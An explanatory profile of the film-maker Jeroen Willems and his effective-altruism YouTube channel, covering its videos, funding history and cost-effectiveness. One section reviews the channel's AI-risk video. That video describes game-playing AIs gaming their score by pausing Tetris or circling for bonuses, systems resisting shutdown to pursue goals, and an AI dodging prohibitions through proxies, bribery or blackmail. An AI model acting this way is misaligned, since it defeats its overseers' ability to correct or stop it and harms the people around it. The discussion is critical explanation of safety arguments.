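# Jeroen Willems, maker of the YouTube channel A Happier World

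## Who is Jeroen Willems, and how did A Happier World begin?

Jeroen Willems is a film-maker in Brussels who runs A Happier World, a YouTube channel about large global problems and what people can do about them. He trained in television and volunteers as an organiser in Belgium's effective altruism community. The channel began in November 2020 with a video about engineered pandemics, which Willems made for his master's degree. Since then he has covered global health, poverty, animal welfare, climate change, artificial intelligence and moral philosophy.

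Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. EA Belgium, in the announcement for its *July Social Meetup*, describes a movement that asks how we can use our time, money and other resources to help others as much as possible. People who take the idea seriously want to know how much a charity achieves with each euro, and whether another charity or another problem would make better use of it. This habit of ranking problems explains why A Happier World covers malaria, farm animals and AI.

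### Brussels since 2016

Willems has been active in the Brussels and Belgian EA groups since 2016, according to his biographies. The biographies don't cover how he first came across the movement or what drew him to it.

Willems later wrote that he had organised or attended EA socials in Brussels since 2016, which leaves unclear when he began organising them. In the first few years, he wrote, people often complained that almost nobody there worked on EU policy, even though the EU has its main institutions in the city. He thinks the policy side is now about as large as the rest of the community, but adds that it is very hard to put numbers on this.

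By the 2020s Willems was certainly hosting events. His profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism (EA), describes him as a volunteer organiser at EA Belgium. His posts there mention many small events, including an animal welfare discussion group, a June picnic and an April 2024 social evening called "Charity Superfight!". In March 2025 he posted an analysis of the group's 2023 and 2024 summer retreats, which he called a small case for small events. In what looks like a reply about those retreats, he recalled that only five to eight people stayed overnight at each, in a house without guest bedrooms. He says organising taught him something about how to communicate EA ideas, the only link he draws between that work and his films.

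### A master's project about the next pandemic

Willems earned a master's degree in audiovisual arts, specialising in television, from RITCS, an arts school in Brussels, in 2020. There he learned to direct, write scripts, film, edit and develop concepts. Learning to develop concepts mattered most for the channel, because his final project was to devise a video series and make one episode of it, and that series became A Happier World.

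He made the episode about engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of pathogens that people have deliberately altered, and ways to help prevent them. It is just under 15 minutes long and came out in the first year of Covid-19. Willems shared it on the EA Forum in a short post, *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?*. He had planned a longer post about the process and the results, but he kept putting off sharing the video because of it, so he wrote a few lines and offered to answer questions. He also asked for feedback and reported that sharing bits of the video on Twitter had so far barely increased its views.

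A film about biological weapons could easily contain information hazards, or infohazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spreads. Willems says that before publishing, he took the precaution of going through the script with a couple of people who had written on the topic.

Pandemics of this kind are a standard example of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which the forum user Lukas Finnveden quotes in a thread in *All of Jeroen Willems's Comments + Replies*, covers both the end of intelligent life that began on Earth and a drastic, lasting reduction in its potential. Under this definition, a catastrophe can be existential and still leave many people alive. Willems's general introduction to the subject, *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?*, made in January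 2023, focuses on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

Willems made a longer version of the 2020 video in which he briefly pitched EA and mentioned the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on the long-run future. He removed that part before publishing, so viewers would not necessarily have learned that a movement was behind the video. He explained that a link in the description already covered it and that the pitch added length without adding much to the video's central claims. A forum reader approved, and thought people in the movement should talk more about when to advertise EA by name and when to simply introduce a problem that worries them.

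### What the first viewers made of it

The post did well by the channel's later standards. It comes first in Willems's list *A Happier World videos and transcripts*, which gathers twelve of the channel's forum posts, and has 37 points from readers' votes and six comments, including a reply from Willems. Only a post about helping farmed animals without going vegan has more points, with 40. These numbers are small and come from people already interested in EA. One commenter was impressed that Willems had fitted so much of what they already knew into a quarter of an hour. Someone who knew the material could fairly judge whether the video was accurate and concise, but the comments don't show whether a newcomer would have watched to the end.

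The sharpest criticism concerned extinction. Nearly eight minutes in, a speaker named Michael Montague says he finds the case for extinction-level events from artificial pathogens very weak, because traits such as lethality and transmissibility interact in ways that nobody can predict well. He compares this to a record label trying to guess which song will be a hit. If one detail is slightly wrong, he says, the pathogen kills its host too quickly to spread. A commenter thought this sounded improvised and objected that Montague had not explained why prediction would remain as hard with future technology. The commenter added that, over a long enough period, a malicious actor might not need to predict anything if they could keep making pathogens until one succeeded.

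The second objection is that record labels do get hits by releasing a great many songs, which weakens Montague's comparison. This does not settle how likely extinction is, because a would-be attacker faces costs and risks of discovery that a record label does not. But the video gives viewers the doubt without the reply. The damage to its main argument is limited, because a pandemic could be far worse than Covid-19, and well worth preventing, without coming close to ending the species.

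Another commenter left what amounts to an editor's report. Among the complaints:

- The video brings up the reversal of the fall in extreme poverty too suddenly. Many viewers do not know that poverty had been falling fast, and the commenter considered such good news a big part of EA's appeal.
- A claim that al-Qaeda had pursued bioterrorism came with no real detail and no clear source. The commenter suggested publishing a document of sources next to the video.
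- The narrator, whom the commenter took to be a hired professional, sounded in places as if he were selling a product, though he was still a strong net gain.

The same person liked the simple animated graph comparing an engineered pandemic with a natural one, and a graphic on how bioweapons can backfire on those who use them. Most of all, they liked how much of the video Willems spent on solutions, which they called untypical of the genre. The transcript of his 2023 video on threats to humanity marks sources with asterisks, which is consistent with the advice about sources, though he may have done this without the comment.

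The viewer who most influenced what came next was Buck Shlegeris, then on the committee of the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for projects meant to strengthen the movement. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists 26 grants approved out of 58 applications, including support for student groups, a short Czech book introducing EA, a doctoral thesis in philosophy and a German-language podcast. A first grant to A Happier World was also on the list. Shlegeris wrote that the pandemic video, which Willems had made as coursework, had left him "very impressed", and he hoped the money would give Willems the time and incentive to improve further. It is the only one of Willems's videos that he names.

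### Why YouTube?

According to his 2020 post, Willems made an episode to finish his degree, which called for a series. He gave no argument for using YouTube, but a reader replied that many people had told them EA seemed underrepresented in video and that YouTube looked like a good opportunity. The following spring, a grant report described the channel as one that "explores exciting ideas with the potential to radically improve the world". Willems was still using that description three years later.

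Willems gave his own reasons in a funding appeal he published in April 2024, after the EAIF had declined to renew its support. By then he had more than three years' experience of the work and was writing to persuade donors, so the appeal is not reliable evidence of his reasons in 2020, although he may well have held them from the start. He does say in the appeal that the channel started to promote ideas related to effective altruism, which fits the first video as long as one separates the ideas from the name.

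In the appeal, Willems writes that EA ideas make up only a tiny fraction of the many viewpoints people hear on YouTube, so he sees an untapped market that someone with his skills could help open. He points to Kurzgesagt, TED-Ed, Vox, Johnny Harris and Cleo Abram as channels that have shown how large the audience for explanation can be. He looks up to Kurzgesagt in particular, which had nearly 20 million subscribers at the time and a target audience he considers similar to his own but broader. Even a fraction of these channels' reach might be enough for A Happier World to persuade, say, dozens of people to take up careers in which they could do a lot of good.

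Willems aims the channel at people aged 16 to 35 who are interested in science and in improving the lives of others. He hopes they will give to effective charities, eat fewer animal products and look for work with a large positive impact. He does not explain the age range, but it suits the last of these aims, since most people settle on a line of work between those ages.

Scarcity alone is weak support for Willems's argument, since a subject can be rare on YouTube because few people want to watch it. The big explainer channels show that demand for explanation exists, but most channels in the field stay small, and Willems concedes that many successful YouTubers worked for years before they found an audience. His better example is Rational Animations, a channel by two members of the EA community that won its first EAIF grant in the same round as his. Shlegeris, a funder who had looked at the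 channel closely, thought at the time that it would most likely never produce much strong content, and its success surprised him. By 2024 Willems could cite it as proof of how quickly things can change on YouTube. One success is not enough to establish a pattern, but this one is useful evidence because Rational Animations had similar ideas and a similar start to A Happier World.

Shlegeris also made a case for other media in the same set of grant reports. In support of a Czech project to give away books, he noted that 23% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey had named books as an important factor in their involvement, and that someone who finishes a book has spent more time with the ideas than someone who watches a video. He is surely right that books offer more depth. But this is weaker evidence about how best to introduce people to the ideas, because the survey covered people who had already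 joined, and video had too little EA material to have brought many of them in.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Willems guessed that people rarely share the forum's posts more widely because they are full of jargon and address readers who already belong to the community. Elsewhere on the forum, he objected to "MEARO", a new abbreviation for a local EA group, saying that nobody could work out its meaning without prior context. He has also argued that YouTube channels and podcasts for a broad audience could be highly effective and deserve funding, while acknowledging that he has a personal interest because he owns such a channel.

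## What has the channel made, with whom, and what did it say about AI?

By April 2024, Willems counted 14 long videos on A Happier World and 26 short clips made for TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts. His forum list includes 12 of the long videos, and two posts from later in 2023 account for the other two.

| Date | Video | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?* | Engineered pandemics |
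| July 2021 | *How to Stop The Deadliest Animal on Earth* | Malaria |
| 2021–22 | *You Can Help The World's Poorest. Here's How.* | Poverty |
| 2021–22 | *How To Help Farmed Animals Without Going Vegan* | Factory farming |
| 2021–22 | *Response to Kurzgesagt: How We Can Fight Climate Change* | Climate change |
| 2022 | *Should We Help Future People?* | The long-term future |
| 2022 | *The Story of Benjamin Lay* | An early campaigner against slavery |
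| 2022 | *What is value lock-in?* | Values that last for centuries |
| January 2023 | *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI |
| February 2023 | *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* | Near-total population loss |
| March 2023 | *Will Technology Keep Progressing?* | Technological progress |
| April 2023 | *Can We Positively Impact The Future?* | What people can do now |
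| August 2023 | A video on sentientism | Which beings matter morally |
| December 2023 | *The Global Fight Against Lead Poisoning, Explained* | Lead in spices, soil and paint |

### Explainers, then a book

In the early videos, a narrator introduces a large problem, gives figures for its size, and then explains what viewers can do about it, which usually includes donating to a carefully evaluated charity. Willems's *How to Stop The Deadliest Animal on Earth* (2021), a typical example, is about mosquitoes, which kill more than 400,000 people a year through malaria alone, over half of them children under five. The narrator discusses a promising vaccine and gene drives, a technique for spreading an altered gene through nearly all of an animal's offspring, and then presents two charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. One hands out bed nets at about $5 each, and the other gives children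 preventive medicine in the rainy season at about $7 per child per year.

GiveWell estimated that each programme saved a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. A GiveWell speaker explains that the figure could be $5 only if everyone who went without a net died of malaria. This is the most useful passage in the video, because viewers can apply the same test to any charity advert. The narrator also admits weaknesses, such as mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide and that only just over half of the targeted children get the medicine for all four months. The short film contains a lot of information, and little besides its subject would hold viewers who weren't already interested.

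According to the script of the farmed animals video, an average American who went vegan for a year would spare about 105 animals, including 93 fish and nearly 12 birds. Giving up only fish, chicken and eggs would therefore bring most of the benefit, with an estimated reduction in suffering of more than 90%. That estimate depends on how much a fish can suffer compared with a cow, which is hard to know, but the advice is easy to follow and much less demanding than veganism.

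In 2022 Willems began a series on *What We Owe The Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people matter and there may be very many of them. Seven videos follow the book's themes, starting with the case for caring about future people and ending with whether anyone can influence their lives at all. Both of the channel's discussions of AI risk are in this series.

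### From important topics to good stories

Four days before the last video in the series, Willems posted *A Happier World survey* (2023) on the EA Forum to identify viewers' "pain points". He particularly hoped to hear from people in the movement who had never watched a video. He expected the survey to take them about half an hour, which is a lot to ask of people with no attachment to the channel. None of his later forum posts reports the results, so we can only guess what part the survey played in what came next.

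By the following spring, he said the channel's focus had changed. It had previously focused on finding the most important topics and explaining them well and concisely. He now looked for engaging material on any interesting topic related to effective altruism, with more storytelling and subjects that worked visually. He also wanted to show things on camera because animating explanations took so long.

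The sentientism video falls between the two approaches. Sentientism is the view that every being able to feel pleasure or pain deserves moral consideration. Willems travelled to London to interview Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, and Jamie Woodhouse, who promotes sentientism. He also spoke to Luke Hecht, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative. The film opens with a story about the poet Al-Ma'arri, who rejected animal products in the 11th century, and includes a "travel vlog" segment, but most of it is an orderly lesson in ethics.

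The lesson's narration credits John Rawls with a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing their race, gender or even species. Rawls did not include species. Later writers added it, and the argument for animals depends entirely on that addition. Willems recorded the interviews in June 2022 and published in August 2023, and he promised much shorter videos from then on.

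He then made a video investigating lead in turmeric. Traders in Bangladesh had been adding lead chromate, a yellow pigment, to brighten the spice, and Willems, who likes making curries, wondered whether his own turmeric was contaminated. He bought turmeric from several kinds of shop in Belgium and tried a home test with a glass of water, but the result was inconclusive. He then took the samples to a laboratory in Roeselare. None contained more than 0.4 parts per million of lead, well under the legal limit.

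The result is an anticlimax, which two of his interviewees had more or less predicted. But Willems uses the search to explain how lead harms children, why rich countries have mostly dealt with it, and how Bangladesh did the same for turmeric. Stanford researchers and the Bangladeshi government warned the public, inspected markets and fined sellers. The share of mills adding the pigment fell from 30% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The film uses curry to introduce viewers to a public health success that few people in Europe have heard of. Willems said it got the most positive feedback of any film he had made. He also said it was a lot more ambitious than he had expected, so the new style did not solve his problem with speed.

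### The people around Willems

Willems usually describes himself as the writer, host, film-maker and editor, but others have helped with several videos. Sarah Emminghaus helped with the scripts on farmed animals, value lock-in and the threats to humanity. Jack Hancock, of the YouTube channel Humane Hancock, hosted the farmed animals video, and Adrian Nelson and Euan McLean helped with the sentientism script. The co-hosts of the threats video are Yusuf, who runs the YouTube channel Leveller, and Chelsea Parks, a circus performer with a social media following.

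Looking back in 2024, Willems was very confident that having at least one other person on a project increased his output. He had set up an online chat group for creative people and communicators in the effective altruism (EA) movement. Yusuf was among those who asked to join, and the group merged into a larger EA group in March 2023. Willems also announced two online meetups for creative people and communicators, in November 2022 and February 2023. After one *EA Creatives and Communicators Meetup*, a participant named Jeffrey proposed a cooperative for altruistic media, and Willems suggested writing the idea up for feedback.

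He also compiled a spreadsheet of video makers who share the movement's values, whether or not they make videos about it. One reader was unsure what to look at from someone whose TikTok account was mostly about juggling, and asked for examples of each channel's relevant work.

### A first attempt at AI

Value lock-in is when one set of values wins out and stays in place for a very long time. In the 2022 video on the subject, Willems illustrates it with ancient China, where Confucians, legalists and Mohists competed until the Qin conquest of 221 BC. The Qin favoured legalism, with its harsh punishments and strong state, and suppressed the other schools. Their dynasty fell 15 years later and Confucianism took over. Every later dynasty embraced it until 1912.

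Willems then gives three ways MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen: a world government, the settlement of space, and powerful AI. He calls AI perhaps the scariest. If machines became better than people at everything, he says, there would be a massive risk of locking in values that are not the best for humanity, perhaps "by the AI somehow imposing them on us."

The argument needs a more specific mechanism than "somehow", and one is fairly easy to supply. People can copy software exactly, and it does not age, so a government that ran its affairs through an AI system with fixed goals might keep those goals in force long after its founders had died. This would not require the AI to rebel. Willems does not mention this mechanism. His only present-day example is social media algorithms, which he says already impose values to some degree. But according to the script of the next video, the same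 algorithms are to blame for polarisation. Lock-in requires one side to win, which has not happened in a polarised society, so the example points the other way.

He says that the topic is very broad, that he is unsure whether any of this would really happen, and that "it sounds a bit ridiculous". His remedies are free speech, easier migration and self-governing cities where Marxists, environmentalists or anarchists could try out their ideas. These might well keep a society open-minded, but they have no bearing on how anyone builds or controls an AI system. He refers viewers to the next video for more on AI.

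### The argument in "What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?"

The AI segment of that video is the channel's fullest treatment of the subject. The presenter signs off by mentioning "my personal channel, Leveller", so this is almost certainly Yusuf. Willems published the segment and shares responsibility for the script, but it is not a personal statement of his views.

The presenter begins with two examples from games. The programmer Tom Murphy built an AI to score as many points as possible in old Nintendo titles, and when it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game. In a boat-racing game, another program kept circling over bonus items to raise its score and never finished the race. The presenter uses these cases, where the designers asked for points but wanted good play, to introduce the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Both examples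 are real and standard in the field. They make a good start because viewers can see what went wrong without having an opinion about future machines.

The presenter next discusses the recommender systems that Facebook and YouTube use to choose what people see. Companies tune these systems to increase clicks and viewing time, which bring in advertising money, and the systems promote videos regardless of whether they inform people or radicalise them. This account is reasonable, but the presenter then says that self-harm and suicide among young girls have risen since about 2011, when such algorithms came into heavy use, and treats the algorithms as the cause.

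Researchers dispute this. Smartphones, group chats and photo sharing spread in the same years, and changes in how doctors ask about self-harm can alter the recorded figures. Even good evidence that social media as a whole does harm would not show that the ranking algorithm was to blame. A single asterisk is the only source marked in the transcript for this entire passage, which also covers depression, romance, fake news and populism.

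Recommenders are also an awkward example because a company that wants viewing time and gets it has a system that works, whereas the boat-race designers got something they had no use for. Users, and perhaps everyone else, lose out. That is a serious problem, but it is a conflict between a business and the public, which even a perfect solution to the technical alignment problem would not resolve.

The presenter then asks viewers to imagine systems that can do anything a human can. People might be unable to switch such a system off, which the presenter says has nothing to do with consciousness or a will to live. Whatever its task, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and gains more power. The presenter quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

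Specialists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals call for the same means. It is one of the central arguments in the field, but the script overstates it by claiming that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like this. A system with a short task, or one that does not plan far ahead, may gain nothing by resisting. The defensible claim is that many goals would give a capable planner a reason to resist, which is still worrying. Russell has proposed a way round the problem in *Human Compatible*, a book the presenter recommends. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence of what they want. Nobody has shown that this would work in a powerful system.

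The presenter thinks a cleverer system would find ways round any rules people added. If it were forbidden to kill, it might build another AI to do the killing, and if that were also forbidden, it might bribe or blackmail people. This too is a standard argument, and a good one against fixing a badly chosen goal with a list of prohibitions. It is weaker against a system that shares the purpose behind the rules and so has no reason to look for loopholes, but whether anyone can build such a system is the alignment problem again.

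### One in ten

The presenter cites risk estimates from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* came out in 2020. Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10. Elsewhere, the video gives his estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30), nuclear war and climate change (1 in 1,000 each), and all natural risks together (1 in 10,000). He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so AI accounts for more than half of it.

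Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. The presenter acknowledges that experts disagree, but adds that many AI experts put the risk much higher than Ord does, some at 50% or more. The presenter doesn't name these experts, and the transcript has no asterisk there.

The script's argument doesn't depend on the higher figures. It mainly argues that people should be cautious when experts disagree about a danger this large, and in the outro the hosts ask whether viewers would board a plane with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. The comparison is effective but a little too easy. Someone who stays off a plane misses a holiday, while the presenter has just said that advanced AI might help to solve climate change and poverty. Caution about AI therefore has a downside, and the case for it depends on what kind of caution is proposed.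 The video's request is modest. It is for more people to work on AI safety, a field that then had fewer than a thousand. A viewer could agree with that even if they thought the chance of disaster was far below 1 in 10.

The presenter doesn't blame anyone for being sceptical, says a short video cannot do the subject justice, and recommends the YouTuber Rob Miles for more rigorous versions of the arguments.

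### What has dated

The writers worked on the script during 2022 and complained in it that they could hardly keep up with recent progress, citing DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Somebody later added a "Future me here!" aside with fresh news to the pandemic section, but the AI section wasn't updated. The script does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months before the video came out. It also leaves out Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, when it compares companies' safety teams.

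Willems's most outdated claim, made in the earlier video, is that AI can only perform narrow tasks such as beating people at chess. General-purpose models now write large programs and do original mathematics.

The presenter also cites Metaculus, a website where hundreds of people forecast events. At the time, its users expected a "weakly general" AI by 2027 and a fully general one around 2040. The script describes general AI as systems that can do anything a human can do, but doesn't define "weakly general". In the ordinary sense of the words, AI is already weakly general, but it is too early to judge the 2040 forecast.

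The presenter's main point in January 2023 was that no proposed solution to the alignment problem was good enough to rely on. That is still true, though the news in the segment has held up less well.

The presenter said that both A Happier World and Leveller would probably return to AI. The August 2023 video on sentientism ended with a short passage on machines that might one day feel. Singer thought conscious machines could be several decades away, and said that people would have to give them moral status if they arrived. The narrator said the channel was "definitely going to make more videos" about AI. Willems has not announced one in his forum posts since then, and the later film he mentions on his profile is about monitoring wastewater for pandemics. However, he rarely gave his short clips their own forum posts, so there may be a clip on AI that the forum does not list.

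## Who paid for the channel, and what happened when the money ended?

The EAIF was A Happier World's main source of money for most of the channel's life. Willems says the fund supported him from April 2021 to 1 March 2024, with some unfunded months between grants. When it declined to continue, he asked the public for $55,000, raised $2,790, and started looking for a job.

### The grants

The first grant, in April 2021, was $24,000. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed it for the EA Infrastructure Fund, thought that YouTube channels about effective altruism might do a lot of good and that Willems seemed able to make them well. He said the argument was similar to the one for Rational Animations, which received $30,000 in the same round. In his report on that grant, he explained how such channels might do good, using Robert Miles's videos about AI safety as his example. Some people first hear of AI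 safety from Miles, while others have already spent five hours on the subject and spend a sixth watching him, which Shlegeris suspected helps to draw them in further.

Shlegeris also said that he would judge any request by Rational Animations for more money mostly by whether the videos seemed good, and much less by views or subscribers. He set no such test for Willems in writing, but the next grant fits it. In late 2021 the fund gave Willems $65,500 as a 12-month salary, partly to top up the first grant and partly to renew it. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) wrote in *September-December 2021* that he had made a variety of high-quality videos, and that some had been very well received by the EA community. They also thought it good for the movement to have such videos and people with experience of making them, and none of these reasons depended on people outside the movement watching.

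The fund accepted 78.5% of applications in those four months, compared with just under 71% in the periods before and after. Daniel and colleagues thought the rate was this high mostly because so many applications came from university groups.

The two grants total $89,500. The full amount must be higher, because a 12-month salary agreed in 2021 could not have lasted until March 2024. By then the fund had stopped publishing its reasons for most grants. Barnes and Zhang (2023), in *June 2023*, explained that the fund had little staff time and had given payout reports a low priority, while a public database supplied basic information about each grant.

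### Output and audience

By April 2024, each of the 14 long videos had between 1,000 and 13,000 views. Willems gave these figures for the two previous years:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Views gained | 29,904 | 39,795 |
| Subscribers gained | 432 | 1,776 |
| Average time per view | 2:19 | 3:35 |

He warned that he sometimes promoted videos with ads, which raised the view and subscriber counts, and that those counts mean nothing if people don't actually watch. He cared more about the last row. The average video ran 11 minutes and 40 seconds, so a typical view in 2023 covered about 31% of it. That year he surveyed viewers to help the channel grow and began to put more storytelling into his films, though the figures can't show whether either made the difference.

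A Happier World had only about 300 public watch hours over a year. YouTube required 3,000 in that period before a channel could take donations from viewers, and 4,000 before it could share in ad revenue.

That number looks low next to the table, since nearly 40,000 views at 3:35 each would make almost 2,400 hours. The two figures cover slightly different twelve-month periods, but the gap is probably more because YouTube excludes hours from ad campaigns and from its feed of short clips when it decides who may earn money. If so, most of the channel's views in 2023 came from ads or that feed, and few people found a long video on their own. At 3:35 a view, 300 hours is about 5,000 views.

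Reaching the threshold would not have paid Willems a salary either, so he would still have needed grants. By the same arithmetic, 4,000 hours is about 67,000 views, which would bring in a few hundred dollars a year at a common rate of a few dollars per thousand views.

Willems saw his slowness as one of the channel's two main problems. In the appeal, he puts his output since April 2021 at about 2.4 long videos and 1.4 short ones per month. That cannot be right, because it would mean more than 80 long videos. The figures would make sense if he inverted them and meant one long video every 2.4 months and one short one every 1.4 months. Elsewhere in the appeal, he admits to making less than one video every two months.

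Willems wanted to publish at least one long video a month and feared that even this might be too slow for YouTube's algorithm. More uploads give a channel more chances, but he had no evidence that his kind of video would take off if he published twice as often, and working faster might have lowered the quality for which the fund had supported him.

### The refusal

Willems applied for another grant in January 2024. On 8 March, a week after his previous grant had run out, he learned that the EAIF would not renew it. The fund gave him no feedback. He suspected that the reasons were the channel's cost-effectiveness, his slow output and a higher bar for funding.

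He was certainly right about the bar. Barnes and Zhang had reported that the fund was short of money after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. They expected the fund to miss out on about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants over six months. Of the applications that passed a first screening, the fund recommended 51% in 2022 and 43% in the first five months of 2023. From June 2023 to March 2024 the rate was 28.3%, according to the fund's report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

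The same report lists only three grants for "EA Content", totalling $78,216. Willems would soon request $55,000 for a year's work, about 70% of that total. Zhang, the report's main author, also described the fund's tentative move towards research on which problems to prioritise and towards community building that doesn't favour any one problem. A channel for the general public could fit that plan, but it was no longer an obvious match.

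Willems later asked on the forum whether outreach through YouTube channels and podcasts was still a priority. Jamie Harris replied for the fund that it was still within scope. The fund hadn't highlighted it partly because it already received quite a few such applications, and because Harris had a vague impression that they were weaker on average. This answer doesn't explain the decision on A Happier World in particular, and a renewal that would have succeeded easily in 2021 might have failed in 2024.

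### Was the channel worth the money?

Willems wrote in the appeal that, going by its costs and impact so far, the channel had "likely not been very cost-effective". He had also questioned other people's spending, asking on the forum in December 2022 why the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The question drew 341 comments, and nine days later he posted *The case for transparent spending*.

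The two grants whose amounts the fund explained come to about $6,900 for each of the 13 long videos that followed the first, which Willems had made as a student. This is a rough minimum. It leaves out any later grant, which would raise the figure, but also treats the 26 short clips as free, which overstates the cost of each long video. His plans for the following year imply a similar cost. For $55,000, he promised at least six long videos and a short one every month. That is about $9,200 per long video, or half that if he made the twelve he hoped for.

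Effective altruists would compare these prices with what else the money could do, even if a production company might find them reasonable. Willems's own malaria video cited a GiveWell estimate that $3,000 to $5,000 given to the right charity saved a life. At that rate, $89,500 might have saved about 18 to 30 lives, which the channel could match only by changing what its viewers did.

Several of Willems's friends from outside the movement gave to effective charities after watching, and hundreds of viewers clicked on the charity links under his videos. He doesn't know how much they donated. If 300 of them had given $300 each, they would have covered the two grants, but most people who click on a link give nothing. Willems believes the most interesting results are very hard to measure. A career change prompted by a video would be hard to measure, but a donor can't assume that any took place.

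Viewing time allows a more direct comparison. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Abramovitch and Austin Chen divided each channel's viewing minutes by its production costs, including the value of the creators' time. They adjusted the results for the audience and the message, which involves a lot of personal judgement. Without those adjustments, the average was about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, according to Mox, which was promoting a fellowship for makers of AI safety videos.

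A Happier World was far below that. If all 14 long videos had reached 13,000 views, the most any of them had, and every view had lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, the two grants would have bought about seven viewer-minutes per dollar. The true figure for long videos must be lower, though views of the short clips on TikTok and Instagram would add something. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that paying YouTube to promote existing videos buys about eight viewer-minutes per dollar.

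The gap probably has little to do with how well Willems's films held people's attention. People watched 31% of a video on A Happier World in 2023, close to the third that Abramovitch and Chen assumed for a typical video after talking with creators. Willems had too few viewers, and his salary didn't depend on how many he had.

Minutes watched are a crude measure, because a small channel can matter a great deal if it reaches a few of the right people. Robert Miles's view counts were not exceptional, but almost everyone Abramovitch asked to name an AI safety YouTuber thought of him first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. Willems has offered no comparable stories about new careers, though he would have had good reason to include them in an appeal for money.

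His main argument was that supporting the channel was hit-based giving, in which a donor backs many projects and expects most to fail, but hopes a few will do well enough to justify funding them all. On this view, the channel's low numbers so far matter less than its chance of a breakthrough like that of Rational Animations.

The argument was good in 2021, when $24,000 paid for a first test of a promising film-maker, but it was weaker in 2024. Growth was slow. Even if watch hours had doubled every year, they would have taken more than three years to rise from 300 to 3,000. Willems conceded that another year might not be enough and that he could not say how many years to try before giving up. Rational Animations is also a less encouraging example than it first appears, because it had received about $4.4 million in grants by 2025. A funder hoping for similar success would have had to expect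 to pay much more later.

Donors on Manifund were more favorable. Anton Makiievskyi, who watches a lot of YouTube, thought the price per minute of attention was already good and could become at least ten times better. His view that it was already good is hard to reconcile with a figure of at most seven minutes per dollar. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund who later worked on the cost-effectiveness study, had watched part of the lead poisoning video and found it well produced and informative.

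### A month's money

Willems published his appeal on 3 April 2024. The full $55,000 would have covered $30,000 in salary after tax, $10,000 for freelancers, equipment and other expenses, roughly $11,000 in taxes, and a margin. He also set a minimum of $10,000, enough for two months' work, and promised at least one more long video and three short ones in return.

The minimum was an obstacle. If a project on Manifund fell short of it, donors received credit to spend on another project there instead of a refund. On 28 April Willems lowered the minimum to $2,500 so that donors could be more confident their money would go to the channel. A forum user named Jason offered to buy up to $240 of credit, the amount still to be raised, from anyone left with it if the project fell short.

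Jason had also given money, citing good things he had read about Willems's work and some evidence that it led to donations. He deliberately gave too little to reach the minimum because he wanted a third donor, or group of donors, to supply a tenth of that amount as a sign that the project deserved funding. The appeal soon passed the minimum and stood at $2,790.

On the forum, Jamie Harris suggested that Willems could work faster by editing less thoroughly, getting volunteers to help with scripts, and using language models for some of the writing. Willems said he was already trying these. He was hesitant about relying on interviews or read-aloud articles, and he had often set himself aggressive targets without much success. In a later comment he wrote that working in the same room as someone supportive helped him more than any other productivity trick, and that doing so online didn't help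 much. If he was right, working alone was part of the channel's problem, and a one-person grant would not fix that.

The donations paid for four weeks of full-time work, which Willems spread over five weeks because of a conference in London. He used the time to work on a video about monitoring wastewater for signs of a new pandemic, which he had started that January. When the period ended on 21 June, the video still needed music, small animations, better sound and a lot of extra footage. He shared the unfinished version with his donors and asked them what to cut.

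He then closed the appeal and paused fundraising indefinitely. His priority was a stable income from a full-time or part-time job. He still meant to finish the film, and thought this had become more realistic because the remaining work took less mental effort and he could do it when too tired to look for jobs.

### Since 2024

Willems did finish the video and announced it as "2 years in the making", with several breaks of some months, which puts its release around the beginning of 2026. It features Jeff Kaufman and Will Bradshaw of SecureBio Detection, a group that looks for dangerous pathogens by reading the genetic material in sewage. One sample can cover thousands of people, including those who have not seen a doctor. Because the method does not depend on a test for one known virus, it might also detect something nobody was looking for, such as the engineered pathogens in Willems's first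 video.

It is the latest long video he has announced on the forum. He said he was very proud of it, but did not promise another or reopen the appeal.

Willems's forum profile lists the volunteering and the channel but no employer. In one comment, he wrote about people who find neither a high-impact job nor one that pays well enough for them to donate. He said that this can take a lot of self-forgiveness, that he had struggled with it himself, and that it was different from giving up on having an impact.

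Willems continued organising without a grant for the channel, and in March 2025 he wrote his analysis of the summer retreats. A larger event followed, an EA summit in Brussels on 7 February 2026. Another organiser posted the call for applications, which appears in the list of Willems's forum posts.

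## What has Willems said about AI risk in his own name?

Willems has written little about AI under his own name: a few paragraphs at the end of a video, one short post on the EA Forum, and some comments there and on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers. In the forum post he says he doesn't think he has the expertise for the subject. His remarks are still fairly consistent. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone and wants the people speeding up its development to justify themselves in public.

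### The review of *What We Owe The Future*

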